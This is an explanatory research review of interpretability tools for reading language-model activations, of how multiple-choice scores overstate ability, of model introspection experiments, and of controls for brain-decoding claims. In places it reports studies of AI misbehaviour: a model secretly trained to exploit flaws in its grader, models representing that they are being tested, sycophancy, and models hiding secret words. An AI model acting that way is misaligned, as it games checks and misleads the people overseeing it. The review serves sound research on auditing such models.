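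The benchmark also changes how researchers score yes/no questions. Oracles built from Qwen models tend to answer "no" to everything, which gives 50% accuracy on a balanced test even if they lean more towards "yes" when that is the correct answer. AUROC detects this leaning because it depends only on how the oracle ranks the cases. On a test for *sycophancy*, where a model changes its answer to please the user, the original oracle had 50% accuracy but an AUROC of 0.83. The informal experiments had found an AUROC of only 0.60 for sycophancy, but they used just 20 prompts.

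Oracles also need enough activations. On open questions about backtracking, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with activations from the last token and 2.10 with activations from the last 50 tokens. Qwen3 8B scored below 2.10 when it answered the same questions from the full text, so text inversion alone is unlikely to explain the oracle's higher score.

Bauer and colleagues also used a language model to write new training questions. It splits a target model's written reasoning in two and asks something about the second part that would be hard to answer from the words of the first. Together with other changes, these questions raised the chance-adjusted AObench score from 0.244 to 0.435. The new oracles still frequently invent details. One remedy is to ask the same question ten times and keep only answers that come up at least eight times. On the Taboo game, this raised accuracy from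 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of cases still had an answer.

### Describing an activation well enough to rebuild it

Activation Oracles learn from questions with known answers, which limits their training to things researchers can check. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that removes this limit. The method comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Chalnev independently developed a similar one.

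A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models. The verbaliser receives the activation vector *h* for one token at one layer and writes a description of a few short paragraphs. The *reconstructor* receives only the description and outputs its own vector, ĥ. Training rewards the verbaliser when ĥ is close to *h*, and adjusts the reconstructor to bring them closer. The standard score is the fraction of variance explained,

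FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always outputs the average scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1.

This score does not require readable English, so both models first train on summaries of text that Claude wrote, and a penalty discourages the verbaliser from drifting too far from that style. Training on the summaries alone gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, and the full training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

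*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) cites a test by Chalnev in which descriptions were specific enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev read this mainly as a sign that the two models were working together, not that the descriptions were good. Simple linear probes classified the same activations better.

### How false details survive training

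If the verbaliser mentions King Jungjong in its description of every text about Korean court history, the reconstructor can learn to associate his name with activations for that topic. It can then rebuild those activations well even when the text never mentions him. Because the mistake is consistent, it helps reconstruction as much as a true statement would, so training does little to discourage it.

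Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the verbaliser makes many false claims about the input, and that the rate of false claims stays roughly flat during training. With Claude Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about a text's theme were right, compared with 28% for named people or things and 24% for finer details. The team therefore reads the descriptions for themes and gives more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim usually made the reconstruction worse than deleting a false one did, but they found the difference too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

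Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the test is flawed because a sentence can contain enough information to pick out an activation and still misdescribe what the activation does.

Denamganaï tested this on a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5 7B. A description counted as better if the reconstructor turned it into a vector closer to the true activation. The original descriptions beat descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. Denamganaï then had a language model change one claim in each description, for example from trademark law to copyright law. The originals beat these altered versions only 60.2% of the time, and the margin of error includes the 50% expected from guessing.

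The altered descriptions still identified the right activation from 40 candidates 95% of the time, about as often as the originals. Changing one claim increased the angle between the rebuilt vector and the true one by an average of 0.06 degrees, while using a description of another conversation increased it by 23.86 degrees. Reconstruction is therefore a good test of which conversation a description belongs to, but a very poor test of whether any single claim in it is true.

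The 60.2% figure may understate the reconstructor's sensitivity. The test assumes that the original description is true, which Denamganaï acknowledges is a strong assumption. If the original claim was already false, changing it replaces one falsehood with another, and even a perfect judge would have no reason to prefer either. The test also covers only one autoencoder and 35 conversations.

Two informal experiments support this. In the first, the experimenters gave an autoencoder deliberately false summaries at the start of training. Denamganaï reports that it reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a normal one, although a judge found only 0.7% of its claims plausible. The normal one was itself weak, with 7.6% of its claims judged plausible, far below the figure for Anthropic's. The false summaries had usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and descriptions of that word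 alone gave an FVE of 0.67.

In the second, on Qwen 3.6 27B, the experimenter added a reward for mentioning names and numbers that occur in the text. The share of mentioned names and numbers that did occur there rose from 12% to 42%, while the FVE barely changed (0.413 to 0.419). Reconstruction quality was therefore almost no guide to how many of the names were false.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, also rewarded true claims, as judged by a language model. When they applied this reward throughout training, the verbaliser made fewer errors, but only because its descriptions became vague. Applying it in a short phase at the end made claims more accurate with little loss of detail. They also found that, over long training, descriptions could reveal less about how a model had solved a maths problem, even as reconstruction continued to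 improve.

### What the descriptions have found

Despite their errors, autoencoders have led researchers to discoveries they could check in other ways. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model switched, and before any obvious clue in the text. These descriptions led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who were not using a candidate list, to suspect faulty training data. They confirmed this by finding English translations of foreign questions paired with untranslated answers.

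The researchers also tested whether descriptions reflect something the model uses. When the model was partway through a rhyming couplet, the verbaliser's description gave "rabbit" as a likely ending. The researchers changed the rabbit references to mouse equivalents, passed both versions to the reconstructor and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activations. When the added difference was large enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house", although the intervention worked only about half the time.

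In a harder test, an AI agent audited a model that Anthropic had secretly trained to exploit known flaws in the system that graded its answers. With an autoencoder, the agent could find the cause of the model's behaviour without seeing the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. However, the autoencoder's verbaliser started as a copy of the audited model, so it had already learned the same information from the secret training. An auditor may not mind whether the answer came from the activations or from that training, but the agent's success doesn't show that the activations contained it.

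Activation Oracles can also perform worse when they are built from the model they audit. In a small experiment with five secret words, oracles built from a model that hid a word became worse at naming that word, but they could still name others.

The descriptions can also suggest that a model represents its situation as a test, even when its output doesn't mention one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked descriptions at 50 tokens in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any of them mentioned being tested. More than 5% of transcripts were flagged in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those the model's output never mentioned a test. With 50 chances per transcript, a grader that wrongly flagged one description in a thousand would flag about 5% of transcripts, so the rates need to be compared with ordinary use, where 4% of coding sessions were flagged. The rate also fell when the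 researchers made test prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld object that activations representing an artificial-looking prompt would give the same results even if the model didn't represent being tested.

Bazzani and Mossing provide the best answer to the complaint that verbalisers only repeat the input. They asked Qwen3 8B to work out a blogger's age group, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. Under almost all of 32 wordings, the model was more accurate when it received descriptions of its own activations than when it received the text. It chose from the same short lists in both cases (three age groups, three periods and nine languages), so their length can't explain the difference. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, did much better from the text alone. Another Claude model wrote the summaries used in the verbaliser's early training, so the verbaliser may have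 learned from them which clues to mention.

Autoencoders can also find secret words. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted an original model's activations from those of its Taboo version and had the verbaliser describe the difference. The descriptions revealed the secret word for most of the models.

### Descriptions of single features

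Researchers also use language models to describe individual parts of a network. A *sparse autoencoder* breaks activations into many *features*, each active on only some texts. One feature might be active on plural nouns and another on mentions of tennis. A language model reads texts that activate a feature and writes a short description of what they have in common.

Researchers often score the description with *detection scoring*. A second language model, the judge, receives the description and a mixture of texts, and predicts which of the texts activate the feature. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) generates each feature's description from the ten sentences that activate it most, and includes ten randomly chosen sentences that don't activate it in the test.

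Random sentences are easy to reject. Suppose a feature responds only to tennis, but its description is "sport". If 3% of random sentences are about sport, the judge accepts all the tennis sentences and rejects 97% of the random ones, for an accuracy of 98.5% on a balanced test. If the inactive sentences are instead all about football and swimming, the judge accepts everything and scores 50% with the same description.

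*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) reports that 101 features in one published set share a description such as "plural nouns". The paper proposes choosing a feature's inactive texts from those that activate other features with which it shares many active texts, so that the description has to distinguish the feature from those others. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses both random examples and harder ones from texts that activate a similar feature.

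A test can reward answers that ignore the description. In a related method, a language model reads a description of a neuron and predicts how strongly the neuron responds to each token. OpenAI's benchmark for this method lists the texts with the strongest responses first. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) found that a rule predicting activity in the first five texts reached a correlation of 0.227 with the true responses, while GPT-4 reached 0.160 using the descriptions. Position within each text provides a similar cue, which can be removed by cutting the texts at random points. On texts cut this way, another model reached a correlation of 0.331 when given the right descriptions and 0.013 when given shuffled ones, so the descriptions did contain real information.

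Detection scoring also uses only existing texts. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) instead generates new texts that fit a feature's description and checks whether they activate the feature. Eight features with description scores above 0.9 did not activate on any of the new texts, although the way the texts began may explain three of these failures.

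## When does a multiple-choice score support a claim about what an AI system can do?

A multiple-choice score measures how often a model picks the right answer from the options supplied. People often cite it as evidence for a stronger claim, that the model would answer correctly without seeing any options. The score supports that claim only if the options gave the model little help, and on many popular tests they help a lot. Similar problems affect tests of whether models can report on their own internal states, and news stories about machines that read minds.

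### How options raise a score

Suppose a model can answer a share *k* of a test's questions without seeing any options. On the rest, it rules out some wrong options and guesses among the *m* that remain. Its score is then

k + (1 − k)/m

On a four-option test, a model that can answer 60% of the questions unaided and guesses blindly on the rest scores 70%. A model that can answer only 40% unaided gets the same score if it can always rule out two wrong options on the rest and guesses between the remaining two.

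Elimination also makes models look more alike. If two models can both rule out two of the four options whenever they don't know the answer, and then guess between the remaining two, one that can answer 90% of questions unaided scores 95% and one that can answer 40% scores 70%, so the gap between them shrinks from 50 points to 25.

### Answering without the question

On some multiple-choice tests, a model can pick the correct option without seeing the question. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small language model to do this from the options alone, then tested it on questions it had not trained on.

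| Test | Options | Guessing | Accuracy from options alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 4 | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 10 | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA (specialist questions) | 10 | 10% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10 | 10% | 51% |
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 2 | 50% | 83% |

MMLU-Pro has more options per question than MMLU because GPT-4 Turbo wrote extra wrong ones. This made blind guessing harder but made the correct answers easier to spot from the options alone. If errors are evenly spread, the formula in the second section shows that the options alone supply about 0.07 bits per question on MMLU and 0.48 on MMLU-Pro.

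A test-taker has several ways to choose an answer without seeing the question. Given the options Mars, Venus, Mercury and Jupiter, a person might pick Jupiter as the odd one out, or guess that the question asks for the largest planet. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, found signs of both strategies in language models. They showed four models only the options from three tests. In 11 of the 12 model-test pairings, the model scored higher than it would have by always choosing the most common answer, by up to 33 percentage points. Memorised test questions alone did not explain this. The models could sometimes work out a relevant question from the options, and occasionally the original one.

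These experiments show that shortcuts exist, but a model that can use a shortcut may not need it when it also sees the question. In *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, Balepur and Rudinger (2024) tested 12 models on a set of 820 questions they built to catch models that relied too heavily on the options. None of the 12 relied too heavily on the options when they could also see the question.

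Newer models that reason at length before answering seem to benefit more from seeing the options. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) compared 27 models on 15 tests. When models reasoned only before seeing the options, their multiple-choice scores were a good guide to their free-answer scores. When large models could also reason after seeing the options, they tended to score significantly higher than they did on free answers, because they exploited information in the options.

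Models can sometimes answer a multiple-choice question from its wording and options alone, without the material it is about. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026) reports that models tested on videos kept about half of their multiple-choice accuracy when they couldn't see the video. Some of that half comes from ordinary guessing, but none of it comes from watching the video, so a claim that a model understands video should rest on the accuracy it loses when the video is removed.

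### Taking the options away

Removing the options is the direct way to measure how much they help. In *answer matching*, the model writes its own answer, and a second model checks whether it means the same as a reference answer.

Chandak and colleagues compared multiple choice with answer matching, in which a language model checks free answers against a reference answer. They used hard mathematics problems, where software can check free answers exactly, and measured how well each method's marks agreed with the software's using Scott's π, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Answer matching scored 0.97, even with a very small model as the checker, and multiple choice scored 0.26. In 85% of the cases where multiple choice gave the wrong mark, it gave the model credit for a problem it could not solve without options.

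Without answer options, accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, fell by over 20% across models, and the best model scored 60%. Several of OpenAI's GPT models moved up in the ranking, while some openly released models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Scout, dropped sharply.

*From Small to Large* (2026) found a similar fall on medical tests. It gave 12 models 2,576 questions with and without options, and accuracy was 31.3 points lower without them. GPT-5.6 Luna still scored highest without options, but its score also fell sharply. Smaller models' scores fell further, so the options had made these models look closer to the larger ones. These figures exclude a fourth test, PubMedQA, because its answers are always "yes", "no" or "maybe". A model can infer that list from the question, so hiding it doesn't make the task open-ended.

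Answer options also helped weaker models more on questions about the news. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that options raised accuracy by 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 21 points for the much weaker GPT-4o mini. The elimination formula predicts this difference, since a weaker model has more questions on which elimination can help.

*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) measured the effect of elimination by having models match a group of questions to a shared pool of answers. The gap between the best and worst models grew from 25 points to 46. On a reading test, gpt-oss-120b led Gemma 3 12B by 3.5 points with ordinary options but fell behind it with pooled answers. Models lost accuracy only when the pool contained plausible wrong answers, so the longer, more complicated prompt doesn't seem to have caused the loss.

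### The case for multiple choice

Multiple-choice tests are easy to mark, and two people marking the same answer sheet will agree. Free answers need a judge, and a model might fool the judge by giving a vague answer or several at once. Chandak and colleagues did not test for this. They suggest also reporting multiple-choice scores, so that a model that does well only on free answers raises suspicion.

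Cost is a weaker reason to use multiple choice than it was. Across 17 models, Chandak and colleagues found that answer matching cost no more than multiple choice, because models wrote longer responses when they had options to consider. But many questions don't work without options. Without them, "Which of these is a mammal?" has thousands of correct answers. Chandak and colleagues removed more than half of their questions when they kept only those that were specific enough and had a single answer, and the remaining questions were mostly about science and mathematics.

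In some tasks, the ability being tested is picking from a list. *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (Lee and Son, 2026) gave models up to 100 Korean sentences and asked which one contained a spelling or spacing error, which is much the same job a proofreader does. With 100 sentences, guessing would be right 1% of the time.

A multiple-choice score is often good enough for comparing models that differ widely in ability. It is less reliable for ranking models of similar ability, or for predicting how often a doctor who types in a question will get a correct answer.

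### A weak test does not show a weak ability

A model that could have passed a test by elimination may still have the ability the test was meant to measure. Leading models are also improving quickly at tasks that don't provide answer choices. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects in areas such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. Guessing won't produce an acceptable building design, so the score expected by chance is close to zero.

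The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The newsletter Import AI (2026) dates that update to July 2026.

Open-ended tests have limits too. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) point out that the index's projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score would not show that AI can take over a whole profession.

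### Can models report what is in their own activations?

Some researchers claim that language models can *introspect*, meaning they can report on their own internal states. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this on Anthropic's Claude models with *concept injection*. To get a vector for a concept such as bread, Lindsey recorded the model's activations as it was about to answer "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher might inject a thought, added the bread vector to its activations on some trials, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about.

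Claude Opus 4.1 reported that a concept had been injected and named it about 20% of the time at the best layer and injection strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. The model had no list of concepts to choose from, so lucky guesses can't explain the result.

Adding a vector for "bread" makes a model more likely to say "bread", whether or not it has noticed the injection. Lindsey therefore counted a trial only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the concept. Two later studies measured noticing the injection and naming the concept separately. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested two large open models on 821 concepts. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, tested models that also process images, while showing them a plain grey picture. As a control, they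 made the same injections but asked the models only for the first word that came to mind.

| Model | Reported an injection | Named the concept | Named it in the control | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B (best layer for each score) | 53.9% | 13.9% | not tested | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (best layer) | 31.7% | 12.9% | not tested | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.7% | 31.3% | 3.3% | 3 of 972 |
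| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.3% | 3.3% | 8.7% | 0 of 151 |

Gemma named the concept almost ten times as often when asked about injected thoughts as in the control, so the injection did more than put a word in its output. But when the picture showed an unrelated object, Gemma's success rate fell from about 35% to 3%, counting near-synonyms as correct. Qwen3-VL-8B reported injections most often but named the concept less often than in the control.

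When the two larger models named the wrong concept, their guesses had little to do with the injected one. Qwen3-235B said "apple" in 75% of these cases. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual without knowing what it is. The false-alarm counts for these two models come from few trials, and even with no false alarms in 30 trials, the true rate could still be nearly 10%.

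### Yes-or-no questions and longer lists

A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested a version of Gemma 3 27B that had not yet been trained to act as an assistant. The model reported an injection on about 40% of trials that had one and 42% of trials that did not, so its reports did not distinguish between the two.

Even a low false-alarm rate isn't enough to show that a model detects injections if the injection itself makes the model say "yes". In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) found that Llama 3.1 8B appeared to detect some injections with 97% accuracy after they adjusted for its usual preference for "no". But the same injections pushed the model just as strongly towards "yes" when the researchers asked it whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment.

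Hahami and colleagues injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked the model which one, so a general tendency to say "yes" couldn't raise its score. The model was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing, but it succeeded only when the injection was in the early layers.

In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) added "none" to a choice of ten positions, so that one question tested both detection and location. Averaged over six ways of labelling the positions, Gemma 3 12B found the right position 66% of the time and correctly answered "none" on 88% of trials without an injection. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 44% and 63% on the same measures, but its results depended heavily on the labels. Llama answered "none" on only 13% of trials without an injection when the labels were digits in a random order. A score from one set of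 labels could therefore be very misleading.

Finding the position of a change doesn't require knowing its content. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tested whether a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model could pick the injected concept from a list of nine. They removed the injection before asking, so it could not directly push the model towards an answer. With the best of 24 prompts, the choices carried 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits of information, enough to choose reliably among about three concepts. The model almost always identified "programming" but never "cats" or "bread".

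Pearson-Vogel and colleagues read these choices from one of the model's last layers, where the signal was stronger than in its actual output. The result is therefore better evidence of what a researcher can extract from the model than of what the model would report. Similarly, Activation Oracles often picked the right reason from four options but rarely gave it unprompted.

### Leaving out the other explanation

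A test's answer options can also exclude the explanation a critic would suggest. Lindsey's model could report an injected thought or no injected thought. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, without any change to its activations.

Given only the original two answers, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B rarely reported an injection on ordinary trials, much like Claude, but they often reported one when only the prompt had changed. Singh and colleagues then added a third answer, that someone had manipulated the text, and neither model could reliably tell the two kinds of manipulation apart. Their success with two answers may show only that they can detect that something is odd. Singh and colleagues don't conclude that models lack introspection, and they didn't have access to the Claude model that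 Lindsey tested.

A failure to report an injection is also ambiguous, because a model's activations may contain information that its answers don't reflect. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, found that eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters did no better than chance at reporting whether their activations had changed. But linear probes detected the change from the activations with 75% and 96% accuracy in the two models tested. A model trained to report this kind of change did so almost perfectly, even on examples that were not in its training.

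Together, these studies support only the claim that some models can sometimes detect an artificial change to their activations, and a few can sometimes name it. They don't show that a model's account of its ordinary reasoning is accurate, because in ordinary use nobody has injected a known answer to check it against.

### Headlines about reading minds

News stories about brain decoding often leave out the list of options the system chose from. The "record 75% accuracy" that *The Mainichi* reported for imagined pictures comes from choices between two pictures, but readers could take it to mean that the system recovered three out of four imagined pictures.

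The same decoder would score much lower with a longer list of candidates. In the bell-curve model from the second section, a decoder that is right 75.6% of the time with two candidates would be right about 33% of the time with ten and 8% with a hundred. A headline could report this decoder's accuracy as 8%, which would be a better guide to how often it could single out what someone had imagined.

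UT Austin's headline about the fMRI language decoder by Tang, Huth and colleagues was "Brain Activity Decoder Can Reveal Stories in People's Minds". That headline is closer to what the researchers did, because their decoder did not choose from a list containing the true story. But "reveal stories" suggests more detail than the gist the decoder recovers, and the "people" are volunteers who have already spent many hours in a scanner.

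## Which controls separate identification from reconstruction?

Readers could better judge the headline about stories in people's minds if they knew which parts of the output depended on the scan. Researchers can find this out with controls, most of which need no new recordings. The simplest controls check whether the output depends on the recorded activity at all. A decoder that only picks from a set of candidates should pass these, so other controls test whether the output captures detail within a category and content absent from training.

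### Null inputs

The researcher feeds the trained decoder a null input, such as noise, shuffled activity or the recording from a different trial. Whatever the output still gets right must come from the training data, the generator or chance. When researchers tested EEG-to-text systems this way, the systems often scored as well on noise as on EEG.

To measure the null score, Zhang and colleagues recommend giving the decoder a recording from another trial and keeping everything else the same, including the generator's random seeds. A recording from another trial has the normal range of values, whereas pure noise might make the decoder produce odd outputs and lower the null score too much.

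The null input has to go through the whole procedure, including any selection of outputs. Suppose a team generates five pictures per scan, keeps the one most similar to the target, and then runs a pairwise test with the same similarity measure. If the scan contributes nothing and the five pictures vary independently, the chosen picture's similarity to the target is the largest of five random values. The picture passes if that value is higher than one more random value, its similarity to the distractor, which happens five times in six. The null score is therefore 83%, although the nominal chance level is 50%. Kamitani and Shirakawa warn that a shallow control, which leaves out the selection step, would miss this.

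A decoder that detects only a picture's category will easily beat its null score, so this control can't show how much detail the decoder recovers. The null input may also change more than the researcher intended. For example, shuffling each voxel separately destroys the usual similarity between neighbouring voxels as well as the information about the picture. Kamitani and Shirakawa suggest comparing several imperfect controls when no clean one exists. They add that the result depends on the test conditions, since a decoder may beat its null score on new trials from the same session but not on trials from a different day.

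### A baseline that receives everything except the activity

A null input tests a decoder that has already trained on real activity. To find out what the rest of the experiment reveals, a researcher can train a second system on everything except the activity. That system still receives the training pictures or texts, the order and timing of the trials, and any cue on the screen.

Mayo and colleagues ran part of this control when they retrained reconstruction methods, including the fMRI language decoder by Tang, Huth and colleagues, on random numbers instead of brain data. The decoder's output scored about 0.79 on BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the meaning of two texts. Its word error rate was about 110%, so it made more errors than there were words in the true text. A seemingly high BERTScore of 0.8 for a decoded story would therefore be close to the score without brain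 data.

A decoder that only identifies will also beat this baseline, because it does use the activity. Nor can the baseline detect leaks within the recordings. Zhang and colleagues describe an EEG study of four imagined arm movements that reported 72.3% accuracy, where guessing would give 25%. The study made noisy copies of its trials before dividing them into training and test sets, so copies of one trial could end up in both. Splitting the data by whole trials or sessions before copying them would prevent this.

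Recordings can also contain brain responses to cues. In NSD-Imagery, a letter on the screen indicated which picture participants should imagine. A decoder trained on these scans could learn the brain's response to the letter. It would still pass a null-input test, because a scan from another trial contains the response to a different letter. Zhang and colleagues suggest testing whether the response to the cue alone is enough, or changing which letter goes with which picture. This doesn't affect decoders trained only on seen pictures, such as those in the earlier comparison.

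### Distractors from the target's own category

Researchers can control for category detection by grouping the test items by category and drawing each distractor from the target's group. A decoder that detects only categories scores 50% on these pairs, however well it does on random pairs. Zhang and colleagues ask researchers to report the share of distractors from the target's category.

A score above 50% shows that the decoder picks up something finer than the category, but this may be a simple property. If one giraffe fills the frame and another stands on the horizon, overall brightness could be enough to tell them apart. Researchers can test for this by matching the distractors to the target on one property at a time. If accuracy falls to 50% once the pictures have the same brightness, the decoder was relying on brightness.

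The control needs a test set with several similar items. NSD-Imagery has only six complex scenes, so it offers few close distractors.

### Accuracy against the length of the list

A single test with a long list is enough to draw the whole curve of accuracy against list length. Suppose the target beats w of the N − 1 distractors on one trial. Zheng and colleagues show that the share of random shorter lists of k items, including the target, on which it would come first is

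C(w, k − 1) / C(N − 1, k − 1)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The target that ranked fifth out of 100 in the earlier example would come first on 68% of random lists of ten. The average over all trials gives the accuracy for that length. If a decoder's score for one candidate depends on the others, as it does with decision trees, the researcher has to retrain it for each length.

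The shape of the curve can reveal a decoder that detects only categories. With K equally common categories and N randomly drawn candidates, its accuracy is

(K/N) × [1 − (1 − 1/K)^N]

As the list gets longer, the part in square brackets approaches 1, so accuracy levels off at K times chance. With forty categories, accuracy is 37 times chance for 100 candidates and 40 times chance for 1,000 or more. The bell-curve decoder in the second section is not limited to categories. Its accuracy relative to chance rises from 26 times with 100 candidates to 88 times with 1,000, and keeps rising with longer lists.

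This difference shows only when the list is long compared with the number of categories. For lists longer than the one tested, Slavutsky and Benjamini offer CleaneX, a neural network that predicts accuracy from the decoder's raw scores and its accuracy on shorter lists. It made very few large errors compared with competing methods. But an accuracy curve from random candidates, extrapolated or not, doesn't show whether the decoder could reject a near-copy of the target.

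### Classes absent from training

The most demanding of these controls is to remove a whole class of content from training and then test the decoder on that class. The researcher has to choose the class by both meaning and appearance, because removing pictures labelled "skiing" achieves little if the training set still contains snowboarders on the same slopes.

The next step is to look for near-duplicates. For each test picture, the researcher can use a similarity measure such as DreamSim to find the closest few training pictures, then inspect them by eye. Shirakawa and colleagues describe a study by Orima and colleagues that reconstructed textures from EEG, using 191 patches cut from 21 textures. The study left out one patch at a time, so on average about eight patches of the same texture stayed in training. In a study by Dado and colleagues, the test images came from the averaged features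 of the training categories, so a decoder could have done well by returning a category average. Dado and colleagues redesigned the split to address this.

Shirakawa and colleagues recommend testing with pictures that are not on the internet, because CLIP and the generator may also have been trained on the test pictures. They also object to tuning a decoder on the test scans, even without the pictures, because those scans should be new to the decoder.

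When a class is held out of training, the candidate set must include the training classes, and ideally the individual training items. A decoder that can return only trained classes will score 0% on the held-out class, which is below chance. If the candidates are all test items, the same decoder can still score above 50% in pairwise identification, as happened when Shirakawa and colleagues removed clusters from the training data. A second decoder, trained on the same number of items but with the class left in, shows how much of the loss comes from having less data.

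A decoder that succeeds on one removed class may fail on others. It might handle skiing by combining snow with sport, but have nothing suitable to combine for a picture taken through a microscope, so the researcher should remove several different classes in turn.

Decoders sometimes work on unfamiliar content. In *Inter-individual and inter-site neural code conversion without shared stimuli*, Wang, Ho and colleagues (2025) trained a converter that turns one person's scans into the pattern expected from another person's brain. The second person's decoder then produces the picture. They trained the converter on half of the training categories and the decoder on the other half, and tested them on pictures from categories in neither half. The results were about as accurate as when both had trained on the same pictures. The study is from Kamitani's group and uses the same kind of features as iCNN.

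### Was the information missing, or only the training?

The main objection to these tests is that a decoder may fail because its training set was too narrow, even though the scans contain the necessary information. This happened in the simulations by Shirakawa and colleagues, where adding other clusters to the training set fixed the failure.

A researcher can check part of this without brain data, using the best point that Otsuka and colleagues calculate for ridge regression. The researcher calculates this point for every picture in the missing class and runs the identification test on these points instead of the decoded features. If the points fail the test, as in the earlier example of skiing and surfing, the training set is too narrow for identification to work even with a perfect scan.

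When Otsuka and colleagues decoded real scans from Deeprecon, the errors tended to be largest for pictures whose features lay farthest from their best points. This suggests that narrow training limited the decoder in practice.

If the best points pass, narrow training may still be the cause, because a noisy decoder learns little about features that hardly vary in training. The researcher can then replace some training items with more varied ones, without adding any from the missing class or changing the total. If accuracy on the missing class rises, the scans contained useful information that the first decoder didn't use.

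Repeated recordings test the signal more directly. The researcher shows each picture in the missing class many times, splits its recordings in half, and averages each half. The test is whether a picture's first average resembles its own second average more than those of the other pictures. This needs no latent features or training. If the halves match but the decoder fails, the problem is in the decoder or its training. If they don't match even after many repeats, more varied training pictures are unlikely to help. A match shows only that the recordings differ between pictures, which could be due to something as simple as brightness.

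Zhang and colleagues also suggest comparing how much the decoded and true features vary. They calculate the effective number of dimensions as (ΣV)²/ΣV², where V is the variance along each independent direction. Ten equal variances give 10, and one dominant variance gives a value close to 1. If the true features have 30 effective dimensions and the decoded ones have five, the decoder's output has collapsed to fewer dimensions, but either noise or narrow training could be responsible.

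If narrow training caused the failure, the failure is still evidence against a claim that this decoder can reconstruct arbitrary pictures, but not against the recording method or a decoder trained on more varied pictures.

### A measure the method did not optimise

A fair test needs a measure that played no part in producing or selecting the output. Otherwise the test may be circular, like the CLIP scores in the reanalysis of imagined pictures. It can be hard to tell whether a measure is independent. For example, one of the image-recognition networks that Shirakawa and colleagues used as a measure in that reanalysis comes from the same OpenAI paper as CLIP, so it may not be fully independent of a method that optimises CLIP features.

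They also criticise the Inception Score. It measures how natural and varied a set of images is without comparing any image with its target, so a generator that didn't use the scan could score well.

One independent measure is not enough, because a method can score well on visual detail and poorly on meaning. On NSD-Imagery, iCNN had the highest pixel correlation for both seen and imagined pictures, but the lowest CLIP score of the five methods whose outputs human raters could match above chance. Zhang and colleagues therefore want studies to report the two kinds of score separately. A decoder that detects only categories should do well on meaning and poorly on visual detail, especially when the distractors share the target's category.

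If all the pictures have similar features, a decoder that always returns the average will correlate well with each of them. Wang and colleagues also correlated each feature separately across the test pictures, and a decoder with constant output can't do well on that measure.

A low score on an independent measure doesn't always mean the decoder failed. Pixel correlation, for example, can drop sharply when an object is the right shape but slightly out of place.

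### Descriptions by blind judges

If a picture is a reconstruction, people who have never seen the target should be able to learn something about it from the picture. One control tests this by giving judges only the output, with no list of options, and asking them to write down the objects, colours, numbers and positions they see. Other people then compare these details with the target. Speech studies use the same approach when they ask listeners to write down what they hear.

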